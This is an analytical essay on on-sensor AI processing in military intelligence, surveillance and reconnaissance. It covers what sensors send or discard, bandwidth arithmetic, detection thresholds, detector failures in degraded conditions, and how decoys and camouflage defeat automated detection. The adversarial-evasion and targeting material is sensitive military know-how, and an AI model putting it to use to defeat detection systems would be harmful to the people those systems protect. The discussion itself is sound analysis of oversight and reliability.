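# Processing Military Sensor Data on the Sensor, and When People Should Still See the Raw Output

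## Edge processing in military intelligence and the objection to it

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and analysis of information for military decisions. Armed forces collect this information with cameras, radars and radio receivers on aircraft, satellites, ships and vehicles. Usually, the sensor's recordings travel by radio link to a centre, which may be on another continent, where people work out what they show. Edge processing means analysing the data on or near the device that collects it instead. On-sensor processing is the narrower term for analysis by a computer inside the sensor or on the aircraft, satellite or ground unit that carries it.

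A sensor that analyses its own data can send a detection record, a short machine-written entry giving what the software detected, where, when and with what confidence. It does not have to send the raw sensor output, which is the image, video, radar return or signal before any software has interpreted it. This saves time and reduces the load on the radio link, but the person reading the entry may have no raw output to check it against. In *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (April 2020), US Air Force major Mariko Hart argued that her service was planning for the benefits but rarely discussing this drawback.

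### One drone feed, five stages

British doctrine divides ISR work into tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination, or TCPED. The definitions in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) are easier to follow with an example, such as a Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, filming a walled compound.

A commander wants to know who uses the compound. In tasking, ISR staff assign the job to a particular aircraft and team of analysts. In collection, the aircraft films the compound. Processing converts the recording into a usable format, here by decoding the video stream and matching it to positions on a map. Exploitation means drawing meaning from the data. An analyst watches the video and notes that a white truck arrived at ten past six and two men unloaded it. Dissemination gets the note to the commander and anyone else who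 can use it. The stages can overlap or run out of order, and the ministry allows for either people or machines to do the processing.

Exploitation used to take many people. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists a full-motion-video crew of 30 to watch one area for 24 hours, in addition to the pilots, sensor operators and maintenance crews. In a 2018 interview, C4ISRNET's *How the Air Force data strategy is evolving*, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the Air Force's ISR chief, said her airmen identified objects and patterns of life "after staring at that video for hours on end". Supervisors checked the analysts' work before it reached the customer, as Giannetti describes in *Air & Space Power Journal*. The process was slow and dull, but it gave more than one person a chance to catch a mistake, such as a bus identified as a truck.

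Jamieson wanted to end this, and told an audience in 2018 that "PED is dead", meaning processing, exploitation and dissemination. Sensors would now do the first two and probably the third, and people would assess the results and make the decisions, according to *PED is Dead*, Air Force Magazine's report of her speech. People would still do the tasking, and collection would continue as before. Processing, which puts a recording into a usable format, raises little difficulty wherever it happens. The dispute is about exploitation, the stage that identifies a patch of pixels as a truck, for example.

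Military writers usually discuss such changes in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the task and then waits for a person. The software flags the truck, for example, but sends no report until an analyst approves it. With a human on the loop, reports go out automatically while a supervisor watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the machine finishes the task and nobody can intervene. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations*, Cook (2021), a colonel in the Royal Canadian Air Force, covers only in-the-loop and on-the-loop systems, up to the point where the system nominates a target to a human. He notes that many people consider this the less contentious use of AI.

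But the vocabulary describes only who can approve or stop something, not what that person sees. An analyst who must approve every report counts as in the loop even if they see only the words "truck, 94 per cent".

### Why move the work to the sensor

The oldest argument for processing data on the sensor is the volume of data. In 2010 Lieutenant General David Deptula, one of Jamieson's predecessors, warned that the Air Force would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) printed his warning beside charts of the growing drone fleet. Cook cites a 2014 RAND Corporation estimate that analysts had access to as little as 5 per cent of all ISR data. Cook also cites Robert Cardillo, who estimated as director of the US agency that analyses imagery that it would need eight million more analysts to get through the video it expected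 over the next 20 years by existing methods. Cardillo's figure would apply only if every hour of video needed a viewer, so it is better read as proof that the existing methods could not continue than as a measure of need. Analysts already in post spent 80 per cent of their time searching for data and 20 per cent making sense of it, according to Air Force budget papers cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Design for Great Power Competition* (2020).

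All of this is a reason to automate, but not necessarily on the aircraft. Software in a ground centre could sort the whole feed and keep the video available to analysts. Giannetti discusses recognition software of roughly that kind, which cues analysts to look at particular areas of a video they still have. The better arguments for moving the analysis to the sensor concern the data link and the time available.

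Michael Geist, a vice president at the satellite operator SES Space and Defense, gave the clearest version of this argument at a 2025 conference, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Key to Long Range Kill Chains?*. In his example, a small ground unit asks about a possible target nearby. A satellite can photograph the place, but the raw images are far too large for the unit's tactical radio. Sending them to a ground station for analysis and relaying the answer to the unit by satellite takes several hops and typically 10 to 20 minutes or more. Analysis in orbit could deliver a result small enough for the radio in "seconds to a minute". These are a vendor's round numbers, and everyone on the panel worked for a company with an interest in the market. But it is clear why analysis in orbit would be faster, and for some targets the longer delay would make the report useless. The Congressional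 Research Service's example of an ISR operation is a hunt for a mobile air-defence system, which can move elsewhere within 20 minutes.

The threat of enemy attack is another reason to process data on the sensor. The United States built its system for watching video for counter-insurgency, in what the Congressional Research Service calls a permissive environment, where American forces controlled the timing and tempo of operations. In a war with China or Russia, planners expect the enemy to attack both the data links and the sites they connect to. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an air-power think tank, warns that fixed command centres are predictable and targetable, and urges the Air Force to spread its sensing and communications across mobile air and ground nodes. Remote analysts cannot work when the video stream stops, but a sensor that does its own analysis can continue and send a few hundred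 bytes when a gap in the jamming allows.

The remaining argument is the shortage of staff. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's effort to automate video analysis, said in C4ISRNET's *Automation big as the introduction of nuclear weapons, says intel official* (2017) that, for the first time he could remember, the shortage of processing, exploitation and dissemination was worse than the shortage of aircraft. Jamieson's *Next Generation ISR Dominance Flight Plan* set a target of more and better ISR output from fewer airmen by 2028. But the US Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* reported that the Air Force has also been short of drone pilots and sensor operators, and automatic exploitation does not reduce that shortage.

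### The Sensing Grid

The Air Force gathered these ambitions into a concept called the Sensing Grid. Hart quotes its planners' definition: "an assemblage of sensors, platforms, people, devices, content, and services" that would give decision-makers an accurate and predictive picture of their surroundings. The design called for crewed and uncrewed craft that would fuse their data, direct one another's sensors and pass targeting information to weapons. Its listed features included edge processing and heavy use of public material, such as social media posts, to help aim the military sensors. The service thought the system could be working by 2028, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's future ISR architecture could feature drone swarms and hypersonics* (2018). Jamieson was bolder about edge processing, telling C4ISRNET that the Reaper's video would be "processed at the sensor" within two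 to four years.

There seems to be no public announcement that the Sensing Grid was fielded or cancelled. In spring 2020 the planning office that invented it renamed it Sensor Integration, while the Air Force's intelligence staff kept the old name. Munoz's *USAF Sensing Grid concept demands smaller, more interoperable sensors* later reported that a Sensing Grid team was still at work, under a colonel who wanted cheaper sensors in larger numbers. The wider programme changed names too. The Air Force had aligned the Grid with its Advanced Battle Management System, which the National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) describes as the department's contribution to a plan for linking the sensors and commanders of all the services. By September 2025 officials were talking instead about the Department of the Air Force (DAF) Battle Network, which Nellis Air Force Base's *DAF Battle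 Network as lethal as ever, says C3BM leader* describes as a "system-of-systems" that connects sensors, weapons and logistics.

The aim has continued after the label fell out of use. *US Air Force adopts new Force Design focusing on sensors and autonomy* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the Air Force announced a new strategic framework that stresses AI, autonomy and integrated sensors.

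Analysts are also still at work despite the forecasts, though their work has changed. The Air Force's network of ground stations used to assign each team the data from one aircraft. Carriere's *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components* describes the network's move, completed in 2025, to teams that take on a problem and use any relevant source. One officer recalled that under the old system an analyst could be looking at the answer in an open source and still have to report on the Reaper's data. Analysts now have more material for catching a false report, but less reason to watch any one feed long enough to learn what normal looks like.

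### Hart's objection

Hart wrote her student research paper when the Grid existed mostly in slides, and its views are hers, not the Air Force's. She reviewed the literature and, in early 2020, interviewed two academics at Carnegie Mellon University and two researchers at the Air Force's laboratory. She did not test any systems or run any experiments. According to her notes, the passage on edge processing came from a conversation with one of the academics, the philosopher David Danks. The passage is worth attention because it raises questions that the planning documents mostly left out, but it can't show how often the problems she fears would occur.

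She writes that analysts who have the source data ordinarily catch some of the misinformation in it, and that more false inputs will slip through the further they get from it. Militaries have long used camouflage and decoys, but edge processing "may preclude human analysts from identifying these tactics firsthand". Image-recognition software classifies pictures very differently from people and can fail because of changes a person would ignore, so an opponent might keep an object out of the report without any analyst knowing that it had been in the picture. A malfunction would be just as hard to see. She asks how analysts will know that an edge program has broken down or that an adversary is deceiving them.

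Her objection assumes, without defending it, that a person watching the feed would have noticed, which is sometimes true. But if analysts reach only a twentieth of the data, most of it would otherwise go unexamined, and even an imperfect detector is a gain. Her objection is strongest where on-sensor processing replaces watching that people would otherwise have done, or where the raw output is not kept. The engineering decision about how much a sensor keeps therefore has large consequences.

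Hart also worries about speed. Defence Department guidance valued AI mainly for making things faster, and she thinks military organisations tend to trade accuracy for speed when they can. Taking human work away from the sensor could deliver data sooner, she writes, "but accuracy of the results could vary". She doesn't claim that the software is less accurate than an analyst, and she has no error rates for either. She allows that machines, which do not panic, might avoid some of the mistakes that frightened people make. Her concern is that users may come to read more into the machine's output than it contains, for example by treating an anomaly detector as a threat detector.

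Her answer to leaders who would postpone all this for fear of falling behind China or Russia is that those states also take errors in national defence seriously, and so have the same reasons not to cut corners. This argument is the weakest part of the paper, because a government can punish mistakes severely and still field a system too early.

The last issue is responsibility. Hart asks whether a junior analyst who passes on a machine's report that leads to a catastrophe would have to understand the technology before the Air Force could hold them accountable for negligence. Hart leaves the question open. Cook, who is much more hopeful about AI, says that if people cannot easily understand how a system reaches its conclusions, it is almost impossible for them to detect when it fails. This makes Hart's question hard, because it would be odd to blame someone for missing a failure they had no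 means of seeing.

The two officers disagree about what analysts should do instead. Cook welcomes a future in which they stop sifting raw data and respond to the cues, alerts and conclusions an AI system presents. He calls this the higher-level task. Hart considers it higher-level only if the analyst can still tell a good cue from a bad one, so she wants junior staff to keep learning the fundamentals of intelligence analysis and opposes cutting analyst posts in anticipation of the software.

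Hart recommends that leaders treat edge processing as a safety and ethics concern and think carefully about where it would be appropriate to "divorce human perception from sensor outputs". Her wording implies that it would be appropriate in some places, and she does not ask the Air Force to stop development or to keep a person on every feed. But she offers no test for identifying those places. She names no kind of task, error rate or delay that should change the answer, so a programme manager who fully agreed with her would still have to work out alone whether a given sensor should send the video or the text.

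## What a processing sensor sends and what it discards

A programme manager can have a sensor send the whole image, a compressed copy, a few small crops, a line of text for each object or just an on-off signal. The sensor can store or delete whatever it does not send. These choices determine what a person at the other end can still check.

### The steps on the device

*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), by Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues at the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, describes the steps a satellite would take to look for ships. The team ran the detection software on a test board on the ground, using 68 commercial satellite images of harbours, canals and busy coasts.

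The camera records an average scene as 290 million pixels, or 1.3 gigabytes. Software on the satellite would then correct the faults the camera introduced and align the image, though the team started from images already corrected on the ground. The corrected scene is too large to analyse at once, so another program cuts it into square tiles 1,024 pixels on a side.

Each tile goes through a detector, a neural network that the team trained on images in which an expert had marked and labelled the vessels. For every vessel it finds, the detector outputs a box, a class (the type of vessel) and a score between 0 and 1. Engineers call the score a confidence, but it is a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, nine out of ten objects scored 0.9 are ships. To fit the network onto a low-power processor, the team converted its arithmetic to 8-bit integers. This lowered the scores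 of three-quarters of the vessels that both versions of the network found. A score such as the "94 per cent" beside a truck therefore depends partly on the chip that computed it.

The software then drops any detection that scores below a set threshold. The team used a threshold of 0.30 for some purposes and 0.10 for others, and the choice affects how many ships the software misses. At 0.30, a ship scored 0.29 does not appear in the output, even as a doubtful case.

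The satellite then merges the results from all the tiles and selects what to store and what to transmit. Ordinary compression shrinks any images that remain. On the test board, detection took 5.6 seconds for an average scene.

The satellite can store or delete the rest of the image. Memory is scarce because it must hold everything until a ground station comes into view, and Goudemant and colleagues point out that the gain is largest if detection runs before storage. The satellite then never stores the full scene, so an analyst cannot retrieve it later.

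### How much bandwidth this saves

High-definition video gives a sense of the scale. Each frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, and there are 30 frames a second:

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 30 ≈ 1.49 billion bits a second, or 1.49 Gbit/s.

Suppose that the sensor sends ten detection records a second instead, at 100 bytes each:

10 × 100 × 8 = 8,000 bits a second, or 8 kbit/s.

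The records need about 187,000 times less capacity than uncompressed video, but drones normally compress video before transmitting it. Once compressed, the same video might need 5 Mbit/s, which is 625 times as much as the records. A tactical radio that carries a few tens of kilobits a second could send the records but not the video. A 10 Mbit/s link could carry both, so saving capacity is not a reason to drop the video there.

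The same arithmetic weakens the case for sending no pictures at all. An uncompressed crop of 128 by 128 pixels is about 393,000 bits. Sending one a minute adds 6.6 kbit/s, which is less than the records use, and compression would reduce it further. A sensor that can send ten records a second can usually send an occasional picture too, unless the link is already full.

Filtering out useless data is sometimes not enough. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of the start-up Edgerunner AI, as saying that a Navy ship's sensors can generate over 150 terabytes a day and that 90 per cent of it is noise. If these vendor figures are right, the remaining 15 terabytes would still fill a 1.4 Gbit/s link around the clock. A ship with a smaller link would have to send conclusions instead of the filtered data.

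### A ladder of separation

The options form a ladder, and each step down puts more software between the person and the scene.

The most a sensor can send is its full raw output, which lets an analyst measure an object again, run better software on the image next year, or look for something nobody had thought to ask about. Some raw output needs processing before a person can use it. A synthetic aperture radar's returns, for example, are meaningless to the eye until a computer forms an image from them. Data described as "raw" may also have been filtered already. *Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence and the Edge Continuum for Joint All-Domain Dominance* (Cartwright and Kandasamy, 2023) proposes a four-layer military network, with sensors at the bottom and national data centres at the top. The layer above the sensors can pass on its "raw data (already filtered at Tactical Edge)", so anyone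 higher up who asked for raw data would get only what the sensors' software had let through.

Compression is the next step down. Lossless compression lets the receiver rebuild the image exactly, but it shrinks typical satellite images by a factor of only about 2.5 to 3. Lossy compression shrinks them much more by discarding fine detail. A person can still look over the whole scene and notice a ship that the software missed, if the ship is large or distinct enough to remain visible.

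Image chips, the small crops around each detection, let a person check whether a reported ship is a ship. A person can't use them to find ships the software missed, and they show little context. Goudemant and colleagues left a margin of 32 pixels around each box, or 10 to 22 metres on their images. The table gives their estimates for an average scene under several arrangements, with the threshold at 0.10.

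| What the satellite sends | Data | Vessels visible in an image | Vessels lost altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection records only | 4 kB | none (83% listed) | 17% |
| Image chips | 37 MB | 83% | 17% |
| Every tile with at least one detection | 374 MB | 98% | 2% |
| Chips, plus the background compressed 20 to 1 | 100 MB | 100%, of which 17% only in the compressed background | none |
| Full scene | 1,304 MB | 100% | none |

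Sending the whole scene with a low-quality background (fourth row) takes about a quarter of the data that whole tiles need, and no vessel is left out entirely. However, the team assumed the compression ratio without testing it on real compression software, so a small boat in the background might be unrecognisable. Sending whole tiles also does well here because harbours are crowded, so a ship the software misses is still sent if the software detects another in the same tile. On the open sea, where a tile usually holds one ship, the team expects tiles to lose about as many vessels as chips do.

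A detection record in this design takes only 65 bits, enough for the corners of the box, the class, the score and the tile number. A person can still judge whether a detection is plausible by checking whether the position is on land or whether another sensor reported the same thing. They cannot check whether the vessel was identified correctly, because nothing in the record shows when the type is wrong. In the team's tests, the detector assigned the wrong type to about one in seven of the vessels it found.

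The military's video formats allow for both image chips and bare records. The MISB ST 0903 standard covers detections of moving objects in video, and according to ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7*, the data can travel as a separate stream with no video. The standard also has a field for an image chip, which West Ridge Systems' software documentation describes as useful when bandwidth is short and the operator cannot get the video. The field can instead contain a link to a stored image, which is useful only if somebody kept the image.

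Tracks come below single detections. A track joins detections made at different times into the path of one object, which adds the inference that it was the same object each time. *The standard exchange of motion indicators by image-based trackers* (Randall and Antonisse, 2011) divides the work into five stages, from cleaning up the image and detecting motion to linking fragments of movement into longer tracks and networks of tracks. The fields in ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* include an identity number, start and end times, a confidence and a velocity. An analyst can use these to reject a track that shows a truck moving at 400 kilometres an hour, but they would not reveal that the software had swapped two similar trucks at a junction, because the track would look normal.

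At the lowest step, one machine sends a message to another and no person reads it. Cartwright and Kandasamy's sensor layer allows this, up to and including fire control. A person can only read a log afterwards, if the system keeps one.

### What later processing cannot restore

Information theory has a theorem about such chains, the data processing inequality. Let S be the scene, R the raw sensor output and D the detection record. The software makes D from R alone, so the scene can affect the record only through the raw output:

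S → R → D

Mutual information, written I(S;R), measures in bits how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about S. The theorem is:

I(S;D) ≤ I(S;R)

Neither the record nor anything a ground computer or an analyst derives from it alone can contain more information about the scene than the raw output did.

The proof also gives the size of the loss. Because the record D comes from the raw output R, having both gives no more information about the scene S than having R alone. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(S;R) = I(S;D) + I(S;R|D). The last term is the loss, which is the information about the scene that someone who already has the record would still gain from the raw output. It cannot be negative.

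Suppose that a road is equally likely to hold a truck, an inflatable decoy truck, a bus or nothing, and that the full image can distinguish all four. The image then carries 2 bits of information about the scene. If the software writes "truck" for both the truck and the decoy, the record carries only 1.5 bits. The lost half bit is the information needed to tell the truck from the decoy, and no later processing of the record can recover it. A second sensor might tell them apart, because it would add information from outside the first sensor's processing chain.

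The theorem establishes only that once the device has deleted R, nobody can do better than D allows without another source. It applies equally to an analyst who watches a video and writes "white truck, ten past six", a note that leaves out nearly everything in the video, but in that case the video still exists and a supervisor can go back to it. The theorem also doesn't show that people get more out of an image than software does. A tired analyst may extract less from the full video than a detector would.

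Most of the lost information was irrelevant, provided that the record still answers the questions people ask about the scene. Let Q be the answer to one such question. If I(Q;D) = I(Q;R), the record is as good as the image for that question, and statisticians call it sufficient. In the example, the record is sufficient for "is the road empty?" but not for "is that a real truck?". So a sensor can discard data without harm if its designers know the question in advance and the software answers it well.

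Much intelligence work does not meet that condition, because the questions change. After a bombing, investigators want to know who visited the street the week before, when nobody had a reason to ask. Goudemant and colleagues acknowledge that a satellite that selects only vessels discards content other users may need, such as damaged buildings. One image can serve many users. The European satellite Φsat-2, for example, runs programs for clouds, vessels and floods, according to UN-SPIDER's *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*. Similarly, whether 90 per cent of a ship's sensor data is noise depends on what people later want to know.

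Cartwright and Kandasamy propose that sensors analyse familiar signals and pass unfamiliar ones up to the next layer. This helps when the software can tell that a signal is unfamiliar. A good decoy looks like an ordinary truck, so the sensor would not pass its signal up. Goudemant and colleagues suggest detectors that take a written request instead of a fixed list of classes. Operators could then change what the sensor looks for after launch, but they could not search data it had already deleted.

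### Sensors that never release the image

*Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) proposes a component that contains both a sensor and a trained model and gives the rest of the system only the model's result. Its main example is a person detector with three pins. Two supply power, and the third carries a signal for as long as someone is present. The detector contains a camera but deliberately has no connection that could send out an image. The proposal also rules out network connections and software updates, since either could turn the device into a spy camera.

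The design is meant to protect privacy, and it makes good sense for a light switch in someone's home. People could trust the sensor without looking at its data, much as they trust a thermometer. Manufacturers would publish a datasheet for each sensor, and testers could put the sensor in front of a monitor showing labelled images and count its mistakes.

But Warden and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could fail. A detector trained on pictures taken at eye level may not recognise the tops of heads when it is mounted on a ceiling, and smoke, fog or unfamiliar clothing can cause similar trouble. If conditions change after installation, the ban on updates makes the model hard to fix. These problems would be worse in military use, where an opponent has good reason to create conditions that the testers never tried. The seal that protects a household's privacy would also stop an analyst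 from finding out why the signal had come on.

Such products already exist. Warden and colleagues mention an always-on camera module from Qualcomm and a smart sensor from Bosch as early examples. Camera makers can set Sony's IMX500 image sensor, announced in 2020, to output full images, crops or only metadata. In the metadata-only setting, the original image never leaves the chip.

### What happens to the originals in working systems

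The best-documented recent case is CogniSAT-6, a shoebox-sized satellite that the companies Ubotica and Open Cosmos launched in March 2024. *The Next Era for Earth Observation Spacecraft* (Rijlaarsdam, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) describes how the satellite photographs an area, detects ships on board and sends down each ship's position, length, width and orientation, with a confidence score. The messages go through other satellites, over a link that is slow but almost always available. Ubotica's *One Year of CogniSAT-6* reported that delivery took 10 minutes from the time of the image. In one mode, a user on the ground can ask the satellite for more detail about a ship, but the reply is also text, drawn from a database of past detections.

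*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite that sends even less. On its first pass over a port, it reports every ship it detects. On the second, it compares the new detections with the stored list rather than with the earlier image, and reports only the ships it cannot match. Two detections can match if they are within a kilometre of each other and similar in size. If the satellite doesn't report a ship on the second pass, that ship may have stayed put, or another of similar size may have taken its place.

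The team knew about this problem and scored the matches twice, once for plausibility and once against the identity signals that ships broadcast. Precision for plausibility was above 0.8 throughout. Far fewer matches were confirmed by the identity signals, only a third in the worst cases, although some ships were not broadcasting and so could not be checked. Errors in the position data initially made the matching fail completely for one pair of images of Port Said. A customer who received only the messages would not have had the images and ship signals that the team could compare with the output.

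CogniSAT-6 also has a mode that runs without human involvement. The software picks the largest ship scored above 80 per cent, works out when the satellite can next photograph that location and schedules the image, with the option of notifying mission control. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) announced a demonstration of onboard scheduling in November.

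At least some of the original images must have reached the ground, since both teams published them with the detections drawn on. Researchers testing a new system need the images to check whether it works. A routine service has less reason to downlink them, and Castro Traba and colleagues list as one benefit that a satellite could skip unnecessary downlinks when it finds no change.

Another recent demonstration followed the same pattern. On 25 March 2026, the Pelican-4 satellite photographed an airport at Alice Springs, and its onboard computer identified the aircraft. Planet (2026), which operates the satellite, reported "80% detection accuracy", a figure that does not separate missed aircraft from false alarms. Planet also published the photograph, so in this case the satellite did send the original to the ground. The company designed the system to produce map-referenced images as well as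 text, so customers would still have images to look at.

In June 2026, Loft Orbital's YAM-9 satellite ran Gemma 3, a Google DeepMind model that handles both images and language, to classify features such as infrastructure on the edge of wild land. According to Lysenko (2026), in *Технологический прорыв*, it did so without sending the raw data to Earth. She does not say whether the satellite stored or deleted the images, which matters because an operator can still retrieve a stored image. Loft Orbital's head of AI spoke of satellites that watch borders and report suspicious events. "Suspicious event" is a much vaguer category than "ship", so it is harder to know which parts of an image are safe to discard.

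The German satellite BIRD separated land from water and detected a hot spot on board in 2002, so only the type of model was new in the onboard recognition that *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) presented as a first. Φ-Sat-1, a European satellite launched in 2020, is the clearest case of deletion. It discards cloudy images in orbit, so nobody on the ground can recheck an image that the cloud detector misjudged and discarded. Radar may be next. Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites* reports that the radar-satellite company Synspective wants to process its data with AI on partners' satellites. The full data would then have to reach the partner's satellite, which would give the companies a second place to keep a copy.

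Military versions are older than most of these. TacSat-3, a small American military satellite launched in 2009, carried a processor that could send results directly to troops within ten minutes of taking an image. For drones, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the contractor SRC developed Agile Condor, a computing pod that General Atomics flew on a Reaper in 2020. Its designers wanted it to detect, classify and track objects on board to reduce the load on the data link. The Reaper still had its ordinary video link, so even with the pod fitted, people would lose the video only if the Air Force stopped sending it and did not record it on the aircraft.

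## Missed objects, malfunctions and deception at the sensor

### Choosing a threshold

Whoever sets a detector's threshold, the score below which it reports nothing, has to trade misses against false alarms. A miss is a real object of interest that the software does not report, and a false alarm is a report of an object that is not there or is something else. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

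Suppose a satellite photographs enough ground to fill a million image tiles, 100 of which contain a missile launcher. The software detects 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other tiles. It therefore reports about 1,090 tiles, 90 with a launcher and about 1,000 without. It discards the remaining tiles, roughly 998,910, including 10 that contain a launcher.

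Only about one report in twelve is correct, even though the software gives the right answer for 99.9 per cent of the tiles without a launcher. There are so many of these tiles that an error rate of 0.1 per cent produces far more false alarms than there are launchers. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the other two rows use invented figures for the same software at different thresholds.

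| Threshold | Launchers reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 9,999 | 1% | 3 |
| Medium | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| High | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |

If the score were a true probability, the best threshold would depend only on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a tile contains a launcher, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Discarding the tile has an expected cost of pM, and reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Reporting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

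p > F / (F + M)

If missing a launcher is 99 times as bad as wasting an analyst's time, the software should report any tile with more than a 1 per cent chance of containing one. The radio link may not have the capacity to send that many tiles, or there may be too few people to review them. If an operator raises the threshold to suit the link, the software will miss more launchers, and the operator may never find out how many.

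Analysts can measure false alarms but not misses. If each report includes an image chip, they can check all 1,090 and find that about 1,000 show no launcher. But the misses are in tiles they never received, so they can't tell whether the 90 confirmed launchers are 90 per cent of 100 or 45 per cent of 200. Users will therefore complain mostly about false alarms, and the obvious response, raising the detection threshold, causes more misses.

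Counting the reports would not reveal a fault either. If the detection rate fell by half, the total would drop from 1,090 to 1,045. Chance alone makes the number of false alarms vary by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000, if they are independent), so a drop of 45 would hardly stand out. An analyst who checked every chip would see the confirmed launchers fall from 90 to 45, but that would also happen if the enemy moved half its launchers away. To tell which had happened, someone has to look at discarded tiles, but a random check of 1,000 of them has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a missed launcher.

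### Failures that look like an empty scene

A 90 per cent detection rate measured in a test applies only to conditions like those of the test. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, measured how far such rates fall when conditions change. They used clear daylight images to set the thresholds of three detectors of different designs, all trained to find people in drone images for search and rescue. They then kept the thresholds fixed, as an operator would during a mission, and degraded the test images with simulated smoke, dust, rain, glare, low light and other effects, each at three strengths.

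The detectors found between 75 and 89 per cent of the people in the clear images. At the strongest low-light setting, which cuts the light to about 1/22 of its original level and represents dim dusk rather than darkness, they found none of the 337 people in one set of images and none of the 1,097 in the other. Lowering the detection threshold would not have helped, because a measure that covers all possible thresholds also fell almost to zero.

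Some of this failure came from the software, not the images. At a third of the original light level, one detector still found 45 per cent of the people in the wilderness images, while another found none. To check the simulation, Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran one detector on 300 real night images, where it found 2 of 759 people. Those images showed city scenes, whereas the detector had been trained on staged rescues, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

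The boxes that the detectors still drew mostly stayed on the person, so misplaced boxes would not have warned an operator. Misses would have appeared only as frames with no detections, just as if nobody were there. Glare was easier to notice because it raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655. It would also be hard to predict which conditions matter. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39 per cent of people through the smoke and 6 per cent through the dust.

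An armed force would normally use an infrared camera at night, so the low-light result is less alarming for it than it first appears. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend thermal cameras, and point out that an aircraft can easily measure the light and warn its operator. But no simple instrument can detect that the trucks below are of a type missing from the software's training data. Training can also be narrower than users suppose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that developers mostly build and test drone-detection systems in clear air, although the systems will have to work in fog.

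Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began applying AI to drone video in 2017, had similar trouble in the field. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, told The Wire China that software that worked well enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, it could not recognise objects in snow or pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, so it could not assess battle damage. Detection scores of 10 to 30 per cent began to recover after the US military collected new images and had its suppliers retrain the software, but this took time, which an army may not have if it needs the software in the first days of a war.

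Manson's figures are less precise than Vinaykumar and Kamasani's because "accuracy" could refer to misses, false alarms or both. The software has also changed since. She said its accuracy at sea still fell short of what anyone would want, despite a large effort since 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. On a drone boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

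Maven's early users could usually compare its detections with the drone video, a safeguard that on-sensor processing could remove. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026), reports that they usually added the detections to whatever system they already used to watch the video. More than half of the detections were wrong at first, and special operators in Somalia disconnected the software because they found it useless. If they had received only detection records, they would have had much less evidence for judging the software.

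A confidence score is supposed to help in this situation, but it can be wrong when the detector is. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was 90 per cent.

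A commander who believed that score would put the odds at nine to one in favour of a missile when they were three to one against. The cost rule for setting a threshold also fails, because it assumes that p is a real probability. The test is five years old and Simpson gave few details, so it provides little evidence of how often today's software is this overconfident. But it shows why a user can't treat a high score as evidence that the software is working.

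The usual remedy for changed conditions is to retrain the software and send out an update. But Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security and safety in edge AI, that keeping models current is much harder when they are spread over many devices, which may run different models and be managed by different organisations. An update could also improve detection in snow but worsen it in forest. If the sensors send only detection records, users in the forest would simply receive fewer of them. A regular status signal can confirm that a sensor has power and that its program is running, but not that the lens is clean or that the program still recognises a truck.

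### Decoys, camouflage and altered objects

An enemy can cause both kinds of error on purpose. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a scenario in which American software searches images, radar and radio signals for a valuable enemy asset, and people review only its positive detections. Decoys cause false alarms, which use up the reviewers' time until they start to ignore the system. Camouflage causes misses, which the reviewers therefore never see.

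Ordinary camouflage already hides targets from software. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where the targets are in the open.

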